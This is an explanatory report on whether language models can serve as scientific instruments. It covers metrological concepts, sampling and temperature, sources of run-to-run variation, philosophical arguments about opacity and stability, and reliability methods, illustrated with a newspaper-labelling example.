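# Language models as scientific instruments: nondeterminism, prompt sensitivity and version changes

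## What makes a tool a scientific instrument, and why a language model's answers vary

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing so that it can answer questions, summarise documents and sort them into categories. Researchers in political science, psychology and other fields now use these models for work they used to give to assistants. Some models run only on their developer's servers, and researchers query them over the internet. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download and store the numerical parameters and run the model on their own machine. A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and researchers disagree about what that means for its use in science.

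Suppose a political scientist wants to use 1,000 newspaper articles to find out whether press criticism of a government rose before an election. Reading them all would take weeks, so she writes an instruction, called a prompt, that asks a language model to label each article "critical" or "not critical", and she has all the labels by the end of the afternoon. The labels become her data. She counts them by month, runs a regression on them and publishes a graph, and nobody goes back to the articles. She is using the model as a scientific instrument, which is a tool whose output scientists accept as evidence about something else without redoing its work each time.

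Suppose she sends the same prompt and articles again the next morning, and 70 of the labels change. Whether this matters depends on what caused the change and what she wants to conclude. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a vocabulary for working this out.

### What measurement science asks of a tool

The standard reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines precision as how closely repeated readings of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same and the readings are taken close together in time. Reproducibility is precision when the places, operators and measuring systems differ. Between the two is intermediate precision, for readings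 at one place by one procedure over a long period in which other things may change.

In the labelling example, running the prompt again within the hour tests repeatability. A colleague at another university who labels the same articles through her own account, perhaps with another model, tests reproducibility. If the original team repeats the labelling a year later, that test falls in the middle category. From here on, "reproducibility" includes that category too.

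JCGM notes that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. So nobody can say whether a model is repeatable until someone lists what stayed the same between runs. That list is easy to make for a kitchen scale, but when a model runs on a company's servers, the user cannot see much of what belongs on it.

JCGM uses "uncertainty" to mean a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the thing being measured. Part of it is estimated from statistics on repeated readings (a "Type A" evaluation), and the rest from other information, such as a calibration certificate, knowledge of how the tool drifts, or experience ("Type B"). One component, definitional uncertainty, matters a great deal for text. It comes from the limited detail in the description of what one is measuring, and JCGM treats it as the practical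 minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that thing. For example, "critical of the government" doesn't specify whether an article counts if it only quotes an opposition politician, or if it praises the prime minister but attacks the finance ministry. Until the researcher settles such cases in writing, neither a tool nor a person can label them with certainty.

Calibration has two steps. The first relates the tool's readings to known reference values, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. Suppose experts code a random 200 of the 1,000 articles by hand. The model labels 80 of the 200 "critical", and the experts agree on 60 of those. It labels the other 120 "not critical", but the experts call 12 of those critical. The experts would therefore be expected to call an article critical 75% of the time when the model labels it "critical",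 and 10% of the time when the model labels it "not critical". If the model labels 400 of the full 1,000 "critical", the calibrated estimate is 400 × 0.75 + 600 × 0.10, or 360. The uncertainty in that estimate comes largely from having checked only 200 articles.

JCGM warns against confusing calibration with adjustment. Rewriting a prompt until the labels match the experts' is adjustment. It may well improve the tool, but it doesn't show how the improved tool performs on articles that weren't used for tuning. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) likewise separates the two steps, recommending that researchers refine the prompt on one hand-coded set and then test the finished prompt on another.

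A calibration is valid only while the tool stays the same. JCGM's entry on the stability of a measuring instrument defines stability as the property of keeping its metrological characteristics constant in time. A laboratory can express it as the time a characteristic takes to change by a stated amount, or as the change over a stated interval. Loss of stability is called drift, which JCGM's entry on instrumental drift defines as a continuous or incremental change in the reading that comes from the instrument itself, and neither from the thing measured nor from any recognised outside influence. A typical example is a spring that weakens over the years. Replacing one model with another is more abrupt, but "drift" has become the usual word for any change over time in a tool's reading for the same input, and it is used that way here.

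Resolution is the smallest difference in the measured thing that changes the reading. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* lists it with stability and drift among the properties of measuring devices. A two-way label has very low resolution, since a mild complaint about road repairs and a front-page demand for resignations both come out as "critical". The monthly count has finer resolution, but it can't reliably show changes smaller than the noise floor, which is how much the tool's readings vary when nothing it measures has changed. If the count for one fixed set of articles moves by ten between runs, the researcher can't tell whether a rise of five from March to April reflects a change in the articles.

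Strictly speaking, the researcher's labels are not measurements. "Critical" and "not critical" are categories without size or order, which metrologists call nominal properties, and a note in JCGM's entry on measurement reads, "Measurement does not apply to nominal properties." The same entry allows the counting of entities, however, so the number of critical articles can be a measured quantity.

Metrologists disagree about whether assigning things to categories counts as measurement. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, circulated for a vote in 2026, has a new chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own uncertainty, calibration and traceability. One commenter, writing through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, asked for the chapter to be deleted because a corrected definition of quantity would bring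 categories under measurement anyway. The reply in JCGM's record of comments was that "nominal quantity" would contradict a century-long tradition. JCGM's uncertainty group also held a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025, and one point it took from the workshop was that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination tasks, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

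The dispute changes what the political scientist calls her work but very little else. She still has to report how closely repeated labels agree with each other and what else they agree with.

### Repeatable and wrong

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high is perfectly repeatable but always wrong. If a 70 kg person steps on it ten times, it reads 72.0 each time. JCGM separates systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably across repeated readings, from random error, which varies unpredictably. Averaging reduces only the random error, so a thousand more weighings would just make the owner more confident in the wrong weight. A second scale that reads 68.9, 71.2, 70.1, 69.6 and 70.2 is less repeatable, but its average is exactly 70.0.

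Once the owner of the first scale has tested it with a known weight, they can correct each reading by subtracting two. Someone who only wants to know how much weight they have lost on a diet can skip the correction, because the constant error cancels when they compare two readings. Similarly, if the model misses sarcasm and so labels some mocking articles "not critical", the political scientist's counts will be too low every month, but the trend could still be right. That requires sarcasm to be equally common every month, and columnists might use more of it during an election campaign.

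Validity is whether a tool measures what its users think it measures, which is a broader question than how large its errors are. A model might label articles "critical" whenever their subject is gloomy, including reports on floods, murders and failed harvests. The labels could be the same on every run, and no subtraction would correct them, because they would track gloomy subjects rather than the criticism the researcher wanted to measure. Repeating runs would not reveal this fault, so researchers need to compare the labels with something outside the model.

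Lin ties the evidence a study needs to the claim it makes. A researcher who studies a model's own "personality", or uses a model as a stand-in for human subjects, has to meet a long list of requirements. The list is shorter for a researcher who uses a model to code text. The model's codes must agree with those of human coders or with a trusted set of labels and, because a text classifier runs many times, they must show two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, which is close to what JCGM calls repeatability. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Lin drops the reliability requirement for one-off jobs, such as writing a set of stories for an experiment, because the researcher can judge the finished product directly.

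The human labels used as an outside reference are also imperfect. In a chapter on research with language models in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out that two trained people working from one codebook produce different labels, and that the same person returning a year later would probably change some of her own. They cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets in which an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the human-made labels were wrong. A fair standard is therefore that the model should agree with people about as much as careful people agree with each other. This is still demanding, and a model whose answers are perfectly repeatable can fail to meet it.

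Their title contains two words that are often confused. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" for getting the same reported results from the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for getting similar findings when the same model is applied to new data. They acknowledge that some disciplines and authorities swap the two, as the US National Academies did in a 2019 report. Neither usage matches that of metrology, where reproducibility concerns measurements of the same or similar objects under changed conditions. This report uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in their metrological senses, whatever terms a cited work uses.

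### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while rare words are often split into several. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically many tens of thousands of them. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

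The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step uses these probabilities to choose the tokens in the answer. The software usually samples, which means it picks each token at random with the probability the model gave it.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities. Suppose that for one article, at temperature 1, the candidates for the first token of the answer are "critical" at 0.6, "not" (the start of "not critical") at 0.3, and "mixed" (not one of the requested answers) at 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46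 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely token becomes more likely and the other two less likely. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect.

| Temperature | "critical" | "not" | "mixed" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.998 |

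The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two runs agree. At temperature 1, two runs on this difficult article are more likely to disagree than to agree. On an article where "critical" has a probability of 0.99, they agree about 98 per cent of the time.

Many services also offer a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely options before sampling. With top-p at 0.9, the software would drop "mixed" and keep "critical" and "not", whose probabilities together reach 0.9. It would then rescale those two probabilities to about 0.67 and 0.33. Lin tells researchers to record this setting along with the temperature.

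There are two common ways to remove the randomness from sampling. One is to fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random-looking draws. The same seed applied to the same probabilities yields the same tokens, but if the probabilities change even slightly, the tokens may differ. The other is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. The temperature formula would then divide by zero, so the software treats 0 as an instruction to skip the draw.

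Greedy decoding makes labels more repeatable but no better founded. It labels an article "critical" whether the probability of that label is 0.51 or 0.99, so the researcher can't tell close calls from clear ones by the label alone. If the service also returns the probabilities, she can record them. Otherwise, she can sample several labels for each article to estimate roughly how close the call was.

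Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving the label, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. If a second run had a 99 per cent chance of matching the first at each token, the chance of matching on all 500 tokens of an answer would be 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent. The final labels might still nearly always agree, and only the labels matter to the political scientist.

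This applies only to some language models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish decoders, which generate text in the way just described, from encoders, which turn a text into numbers that a trained classifier uses to categorize it. They write that encoders are essentially deterministic when the seed and the computing environment are fixed.

### Four sources of variation

**Sampling**, the random draw that produces each answer, threatens repeatability. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 articles are clear-cut and the other 200 are equally likely to get either of two labels. Two runs will disagree on about 100 articles, but their totals will typically differ by only about ten, because most of the changes cancel. A researcher who compared only the totals would therefore miss most of the disagreement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run's labels and accuracy score as draws from a distribution,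 so they run the task many times and report the centre and the spread. They warn that a few changed labels on influential cases can still shift a later statistical estimate.

**Server load** can also make a model's answers less repeatable. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding in the arithmetic, so the scores for the same prompt can shift in their last digits. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied it can reverse their order, and then even greedy decoding gives a different answer. Metrologists would call the load an influence quantity, which is something other than the measured thing that affects the reading. They control or record such influences, as a chemist does with room temperature. Users of a hosted model cannot control or record the load, so they cannot show that two runs took place under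 the same operating conditions.

**Wording** threatens reproducibility because two competent researchers with the same question will write different prompts. Lin cites experiments in which models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera identify four features of a prompt that can make the output vary: its length, its specificity, the order in which it lists the categories, and the role it assigns to the model. They propose a standard script to reduce this variation. They also warn that researchers could abuse the choice of prompts, or honestly deceive themselves, because they are not used to reporting every prompt they tried. Some of the variation may come from differences in the question, though. If one prompt says "critical of the government" and another says "opposed to the government", the labels may differ because of noise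 in the tool or because the model responded correctly to two different definitions.

**Version changes** threaten stability and every calibration that depends on it. Developers often replace their models and withdraw old ones, sometimes without changing the name or notifying users. The 200 articles that the experts coded showed how far to trust a "critical" label from one model in one month. If the same name now refers to a different model, the three-in-four figure describes a model the researcher is no longer using, and she may not know it. Lin lists undocumented model environments and unannounced provider updates as the common failure in running a study, and asks researchers to record the provider, model, version and date of every query. A researcher using an open-weight model can avoid version changes by keeping a copy of the file, but that copy can still give wrong labels, and two prompts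 can still produce different labels.

### Three views

One view is that a language model is not a scientific instrument, because its answers change for reasons unrelated to what is being studied and its users often cannot inspect or hold fixed what produces them. A second view is that it is a noisy instrument, like many that scientists already use, and that researchers can estimate its variation from repeated runs, reduce it by averaging and report it with the result. A third view is that whether a model qualifies depends on which copy is used and whether anyone can check its answers. On this view, a stored open-weight model tested against expert labels might qualify, but a hosted model that can change without notice would not.

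## The view that a language model is not an instrument

Some scientists already call language models instruments. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of their use across academic disciplines, groups them with microscopes, gene sequencers and engineering software. It uses the word loosely, mostly for help with reading papers, writing code and planning designs, and it adds that this help still depends on physically grounded measurement and validation. The political scientist with her 1,000 newspaper articles needs an instrument in a stricter sense, because she wants to publish a graph built from labels that nobody will check one by one. People who hold that a language model is not an instrument think a chemist has grounds for trusting a temperature reading that she lacks for trusting those labels.

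The philosopher Eamon Duede has made the most careful argument for this view. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, wrote about deep learning in general, which includes language models. Deep learning programs pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training on examples fixes the settings of those calculations. His concern was opacity, which means that nobody can tell from the settings what rule a trained model follows. He did not discuss models that answer the same question differently on different runs. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that their justification differs from the one they have for trusting instruments or experts.

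### Duede's argument from opacity

Scientists decide whether to trust a particular model by looking at how it performs on test examples that played no part in its training. Duede thinks the track record of deep learning as a whole is useless for this purpose, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away.

Duede argues that a good test score is not enough either. Training can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave very differently in use, which is known as underspecification. In many fields, unusual cases are also common in total, so a test set can contain plenty of them and still miss most of those that come up later. Perhaps none of the test articles was an open letter, a spoof royal proclamation or a restaurant review with a paragraph about the finance minister. Researchers could judge where the model would fail if they could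 see its rule, but the model is opaque.

How much this matters depends on where the test examples come from. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a test score is probably close to the model's true accuracy if the examples are a large random sample of the cases it will face and nobody used them to choose the model. They doubt that the usual test still works for models trained on something like the whole internet, since it is hard to say what such a model has not seen. The political scientist is in a fairly good position because her 200 hand-coded articles are a random sample of the 1,000 she wants to label, and the experts' labels are new even if the model was trained on the articles. Duede's objection is stronger if she reuses the score for next year's newspapers or for another country's.

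Scientists have a better reason than past success to trust many instruments. A Geiger counter contains a gas with a voltage across it. Radiation passing through the gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons in a cascade, and the counter detects the resulting charge. As long as the voltage is high enough, this happens by physical necessity. Similarly, heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand. Duede calls these instruments "physically mediated", and trust in them is justified because the world causes the reading.

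A deep learning model also runs on a physical machine, but Duede replies that the machine only carries out a calculation. The trained model is one long mathematical function, and in principle someone with enough paper and time could calculate the same output by hand. No physical process connects the thing under study to the output in the way that heat connects a pan of water to the mercury in a thermometer.

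Scientists trust some calculations, however. To predict how a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) will swing, they write down equations of motion and have a computer solve them in small time steps. A patient person could also do this by hand. Scientists trust the result because they have good grounds for the equations and mathematicians know why and when the step-by-step method works. Duede calls such a simulation "theoretically mediated".

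As with a pendulum simulation, researchers know what function a trained model computes, how numbers pass from layer to layer and how to run it on a computer. But they don't know which principles the function uses, or when those principles apply. A user of the simulation can say that the time steps must be short enough, but nobody can state a comparable condition under which a language model will recognise sarcasm.

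Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, hope to close this gap. Duede answered that the methods of the time showed only how an output would respond to changes in a particular input, not an overall rule. He saw no good reason to assume that a rule people could understand existed. Grote and colleagues see some promise in mechanistic interpretability, which uses experimental techniques from neuroscience to find the parts of a network that produce a decision. But they think the work is too new to settle questions of reliability soon.

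The remaining option is to trust a model as one trusts an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem, because a respected mathematician wrote the proof and reviewers accepted it. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because the proof exists and somebody competent can examine it. Even if a model has reasons for its outputs, he argues, nobody can evaluate them.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when people mistake fluent prose for expertise. The researchers asked language models a question about a gravitational-wave signal. Most answers blandly described how the detectors work, and a few contained bizarre suggestions that ignored things every member of such an experiment knows, such as the fact that a detector's orientation is fixed.

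*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, a model doesn't assert anything, which makes it a poor candidate for an expert. It could still be an instrument, since the mercury in a thermometer has no intentions either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs.

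Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which he expects to come from experiments on the models themselves. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) similarly concludes that the beliefs people form from chat systems fit neither the usual account of testimony nor that of instruments.

Grote and colleagues complain that Duede hardly says what the new justification would look like, beyond better interpretability tools. They discuss a rival approach, computational reliabilism, which tries to do without transparency. On this approach, a user may trust a model's output if the model has a history of correct outputs and there are safeguards such as formal checks, tests under varied conditions, use that follows the field's standards, and the trust of relevant experts. Grote and colleagues point out that these safeguards depend on the field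 having settled standards for using such models, and those standards are often missing.

### The argument from specification

If a calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8 on Monday and 54 on Tuesday, we know Tuesday's answer is a fault because the calculator is supposed to implement arithmetic. Suppose a language model labels the same newspaper article "critical" on Monday and "not critical" on Tuesday. If the software sampled these answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it worked as designed on both days. A general language model has no specification for labelling newspaper articles, so its design gives no basis for calling either answer a malfunction.

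*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) introduces two terms that make the argument more exact. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to verify a result. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" provides both. Anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation: 2 gives 6, so it is wrong, while 0, 1 and −1 all give 0. The paper contrasts this with the question "Will AGI (artificial general intelligence) happen by 2027?" People don't agree on what AGI means, and there is no clear way to grade an answer.

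Prompts are often closer to the second example than their writers realise. Stoica and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. She leaves out some of the details, and the system gives her the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France. The answer is wrong for the question she had in mind, but it's hard to say that the system malfunctioned.

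Stoica and colleagues want engineers to write better specifications, and they do not conclude that language models can never be reliable. This suggests a reply to the argument: the researcher can specify the task even though the developer never did. The political scientist can write a codebook which states that an article does not count as critical if it only quotes an opposition politician. "Critical" is then the wrong label for such an article, whenever the model gives it.

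Her codebook won't cover everything, and where a definition remains uncertain, two different labels may both be defensible. Software that forces the model to answer in a fixed format doesn't help much because, as Stoica and colleagues note, such features typically control the form of an output and not its meaning. They can ensure that the answer is either "critical" or "not critical", but not that it is correct.

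A researcher can also specify part of a tool's behaviour without knowing the right answers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) discusses robustness properties, which typically require that a small change to an input leave the classification unchanged. A simpler requirement is that the same prompt and article always get the same label. If two runs produce different labels, the tool has failed this requirement, even if nobody knows which label is wrong.

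So the argument from specification is too strong as a general claim about language models. It works best for open-ended requests, such as asking a model what themes run through fifty interviews. Two runs may produce different lists, and the researcher may have no independent standard for a correct list.

### What variability adds to the case

Duede's argument would apply even to a model that gave the same answer every time. Variation leaves users of hosted models worse off, because it takes away some of what Duede grants.

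He grants that researchers know what calculation a model performs, though not why it works. He treats the model as a function, so the same input should always give the same output, and he treats the computer as a convenience that doesn't affect reliability. A hosted language model doesn't fit this description very well, because sampling and server load also affect its output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a related problem. People may verify a network using real numbers, but the network itself uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the program's output can differ from that of the function they verified.

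Duede takes the term "run transparency" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. It means knowing how a program ran on a particular occasion, including what happened in the hardware. He assumes scientists need more than run transparency to trust a deep learning model, but users of a hosted model don't have even that.

He accepts physical instruments that nobody understands, provided someone has established the limits and conditions within which they behave consistently. If a model's labels change between runs and the user can't see why, she can't establish those conditions.

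A tool can give varying results and still be a scientific instrument. The Geiger counter, Duede's own example, gives different counts from one minute to the next beside a steady radioactive source, because radioactive decay is random. Physicists can work with this because they know how large the variation should be. If the average is 100 counts a minute, the typical deviation is about 10, and a much larger one suggests that something is wrong with the counter. Similarly, anyone who has a language model's probabilities can calculate how often sampling should change its labels, but they have no such formula for how much an unannounced new version will change them.

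### Telescopes, litmus and NMR

Scientists have often used instruments before they understood them, and Duede discusses several examples. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, and the optics of the time couldn't properly explain refraction, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. People used mercury thermometers for a long time because they had observed that mercury's expansion correlated with temperature. Opacity alone therefore doesn't stop a tool from being an instrument.

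Duede's explanation is that these users still had good reason to think a reliable physical process connected the instrument to its object. But much of that reason came from experience. Someone who dips litmus into vinegar and lemon juice and sees it turn red each time has little evidence beyond those results. If that was enough for litmus, a critic can ask why agreement with expert coders isn't enough for a language model.

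Duede's best available answer is that a law of nature makes the next strip of litmus behave like the last one under the same conditions, while no known law ensures that a model will handle the next article as well as the last. This difference is real, and it also shows how much the old instruments depended on consistency. An alchemist whose litmus turned red in vinegar on Monday and blue on Tuesday would have had little reason to suspect a law behind it. A language model is similarly inconsistent on borderline articles, though it may give clear-cut ones the same label almost every time.

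Duede's argument has another weakness when applied to text. He says that no direct causal connection between the world and the model produces the output. In the newspaper study, however, the articles under study are the model's input, so rewriting one may change its label. The label might still track gloom instead of criticism, but physical instruments can have that kind of validity problem too.

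His point is much stronger when the model receives no input from the thing being studied. Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer a survey as if it were 500 Portuguese pensioners. Pensioners' opinions can affect the answers only through whatever pensioners wrote that ended up in the training text. The answers might have the same averages and spread as a real survey and still be wrong about what would happen if pensions fell. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) similarly argues that a statistical resemblance between generated scientific data and real data is not enough to show that the generated data respect physical causes.

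In *Instrumental Perspectivism* (2019), the philosopher Sandra Mitchell offers a way to judge trained models by the standards scientists apply to other instruments. She compares machine learning with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which biologists use to work out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. They put a solution of the protein in a strong magnetic field, which aligns the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms. A radio pulse disturbs the alignment, and the nuclei give off radio waves as they return to it. Neighbouring atoms shift these signals slightly, so the measurements contain information about distances and angles within the molecule.

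Scientists cannot check NMR results by looking at the atoms. Mitchell argues that they trust NMR because they have a theory of how the instrument works and because its results are stable. Stability includes replication, where the same procedure gives the same result at other times and places, and convergence, where very different instruments agree. At some point the theory no longer explains how a feature of the world produces a signal, and beyond that point stability has to justify the trust.

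NMR lacked this stability at first. An attempt on lithium compounds in 1936 produced no measurable signal. In 1941 researchers reported a signal from hydrogen in water but couldn't replicate it well enough. Two laboratories, led by Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell, succeeded in 1946, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1952. For proteins, Mitchell describes the turning point as 1970, when Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR studies of proteins in solution could give structures similar to those from X-ray studies of protein crystals.

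Mitchell concludes that the same standards apply to machine learning, but she doesn't claim that any particular model meets them. As evidence that researchers already accept replication as a standard, she cites the alarm in 2018 over a "replication crisis" in artificial intelligence, when people who wanted to compare new algorithms with published benchmark results couldn't reproduce those results.

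Mitchell and Duede mean different things by a theory of the instrument. Mitchell asks for grounds to think that a learning method suits a type of problem, whereas Duede asks for the principles that the trained model itself applies. Mitchell's requirement is easier to meet and fits the history of the telescope better. But the less theory there is, the more the user must rely on the instrument's stability, and a hosted language model isn't very stable. In this respect it resembles NMR in 1941, which is a reason to say that it isn't an instrument yet, but not that it could never become one. Physicists in the 1940s could rebuild their own equipment, however, while the user of a hosted model can't rebuild the model.

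Convergence is also harder to establish with language models. Agreement between NMR and X-rays is strong evidence because the two methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. Two language models trained on much of the same web text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and trained human coders.

### Collaborators or specialised tools

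Four groups of scientists had a version of this argument in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), where they wrote opposing statements and then replied to each other.

The group led by Eric Schulz argued that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Models make mistakes and have biases, but so do people, and science already has rules for dealing with this. While revising a paper, the group had found that it could no longer reproduce its original results, probably because the provider had changed the model. The group recommended open models that researchers can run on their own machines.

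Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West rejected the comparison between language models and scientific instruments. They argued that language models represent the distribution of word forms in text, not the information a reader gets from it. They objected that the randomness of the output undercuts systematic reviews, and they equated using models in place of human subjects with fabricating data. They expected science to do better with many small models, each built for and evaluated on a particular task, that are easier to interpret and repair. They also wrote that a tool, unlike a person, cannot take responsibility for a mistake or learn from it, so its users must deal with the errors.

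Schulz's group replied that people adopt general models because building and learning a separate tool for every job takes time. A group led by Marco Marelli took a middle position. They argued that one can ask a human assistant for her reasons and hold her accountable, whereas nobody understands well enough when language models will fail. But they added that specialised tools also make mistakes and need careful testing. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, the fourth group, thought that AI should remain a tool however intelligent it becomes, because treating it as a real collaborator would mean granting it something like personhood.

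Comparing a model to an assistant doesn't make it an instrument. Schulz's group itself tells researchers to check information for accuracy whatever its source, and if the political scientist has to check all 1,000 labels, she may as well have written them herself. Research teams do sometimes rely on an assistant's coding without redoing it, usually after comparing a sample of it with someone else's. In that comparison, inconsistency counts against the assistant just as it would against a model.

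The case for specialised tools depends on the tool. A program that counts words such as "scandal" and "incompetent" gives the same result every time, and the researcher can see exactly why an article got its score. But it will miss most sarcasm and may flag a review of a play about a scandal. A small neural network trained only to label articles as critical or not critical would probably do better. Its task is more clearly specified, because its training examples come with the desired labels, and it can be almost perfectly repeatable when the computing environment is fixed. However, it is still a deep learning model, so Duede's argument applies to it in full. Researchers who object to language models because their answers vary therefore have a good reason to switch to the small network, but those who object because nobody can see what rule the models follow would have to go back to counting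 words.

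## The view that a language model is a noisy instrument

No instrument gives exactly the same reading every time. A chemist whose balance gives slightly different weights for the same crystal weighs it several times, measures how much the readings vary, and reports a weight with an uncertainty. People who see language models as noisy instruments think researchers should treat them the same way. On this view, the 70 labels that changed overnight are the political scientist's first evidence of how precise her model is, rather than a reason to reject it.

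*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, applies this view. GPT-4o Mini grades the other models' answers, and its grades vary between runs. The developers had it grade 200 cases from each task ten times each and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average grade. The intervals were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The developers therefore advise readers to treat the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

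### Reliability before validity

Psychologists have long worked with noisy instruments such as questionnaires, where a person's answers can change with mood or tiredness. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the people or things measured. They check reliability before validity because it limits how valid a measure can appear. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability (Lin, 2027, *From Prompts to Constructs*).

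Suppose a model rates how critical each article is from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.40. Even if the experts' ratings were perfect, their correlation with the model's ratings could not exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.50 might think the model was bad at detecting criticism. Without the noise, the correlation would be 0.50/0.63, or about 0.79. Established psychological tests commonly have reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90, and Lin reports that many measurements with language models fall well below that range under realistic conditions.

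To measure test-retest reliability, a researcher sends the same prompt many times, each time in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs. Alternatively, the researcher can decide in advance how precise the average must be, for example within 0.2 on a five-point scale, and stop when the confidence interval is that narrow. If single runs typically differ from their average by 0.5, that takes about 25 runs. Some research software stores a model's answer and returns it when the same prompt comes up again, which would make the model look perfectly repeatable. Lin recommends switching this off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt, although the identifier slightly changes the prompt's wording.

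To test parallel-forms reliability, the researcher changes features that shouldn't matter, such as the punctuation, the order of the options, or whether their labels are letters or numbers. Lin points out that both tests are still necessary when the temperature is set to 0.

A reliability score also depends on what the researcher measures with the tool. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers, each against a ten-point checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. The model returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A coefficient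 of 0.52 is poor by the usual standards, but error-free marking would have produced the same result.

The coefficient was low mainly because of how Zhu had built the answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when they differed widely. For the same reason, the political scientist's model would look less reliable in a quiet month, when most articles are alike, than in an election month. Zhu concludes that researchers can make a claim about the model itself only if they have correct answers to compare with or deliberately change the wording of its instructions.

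### Separating the sources of variation

Engineers' standard method for finding the sources of variation in measurements is a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. Suppose a factory measures the diameter of its bolts with a micrometer. As the statistical software company JMP describes the method, the factory collects a random sample of bolts across the full range of sizes, and several randomly chosen operators measure each bolt several times. If one operator gets different readings from the same bolt, that is a lack of repeatability. If some operators' readings are higher on average than others', that is a lack of reproducibility. The remaining variation is between the bolts themselves, which is what the factory is trying to measure. *Gauge R & R studies*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers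 stability and bias.

With a language model, articles replace the bolts, prompts replace the operators, and repeated runs replace repeated measurements. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) adapted the method to panels of models that vote on which of two answers is better. They varied details such as the order in which the answers were presented, and used the models' behaviour to estimate which verdicts were at risk of being wrong. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the majority of a 17-model panel was wrong about 23% of the time. The method ranked the verdicts by risk without using the correct answers, and about 6% of the safest-ranked half were wrong.

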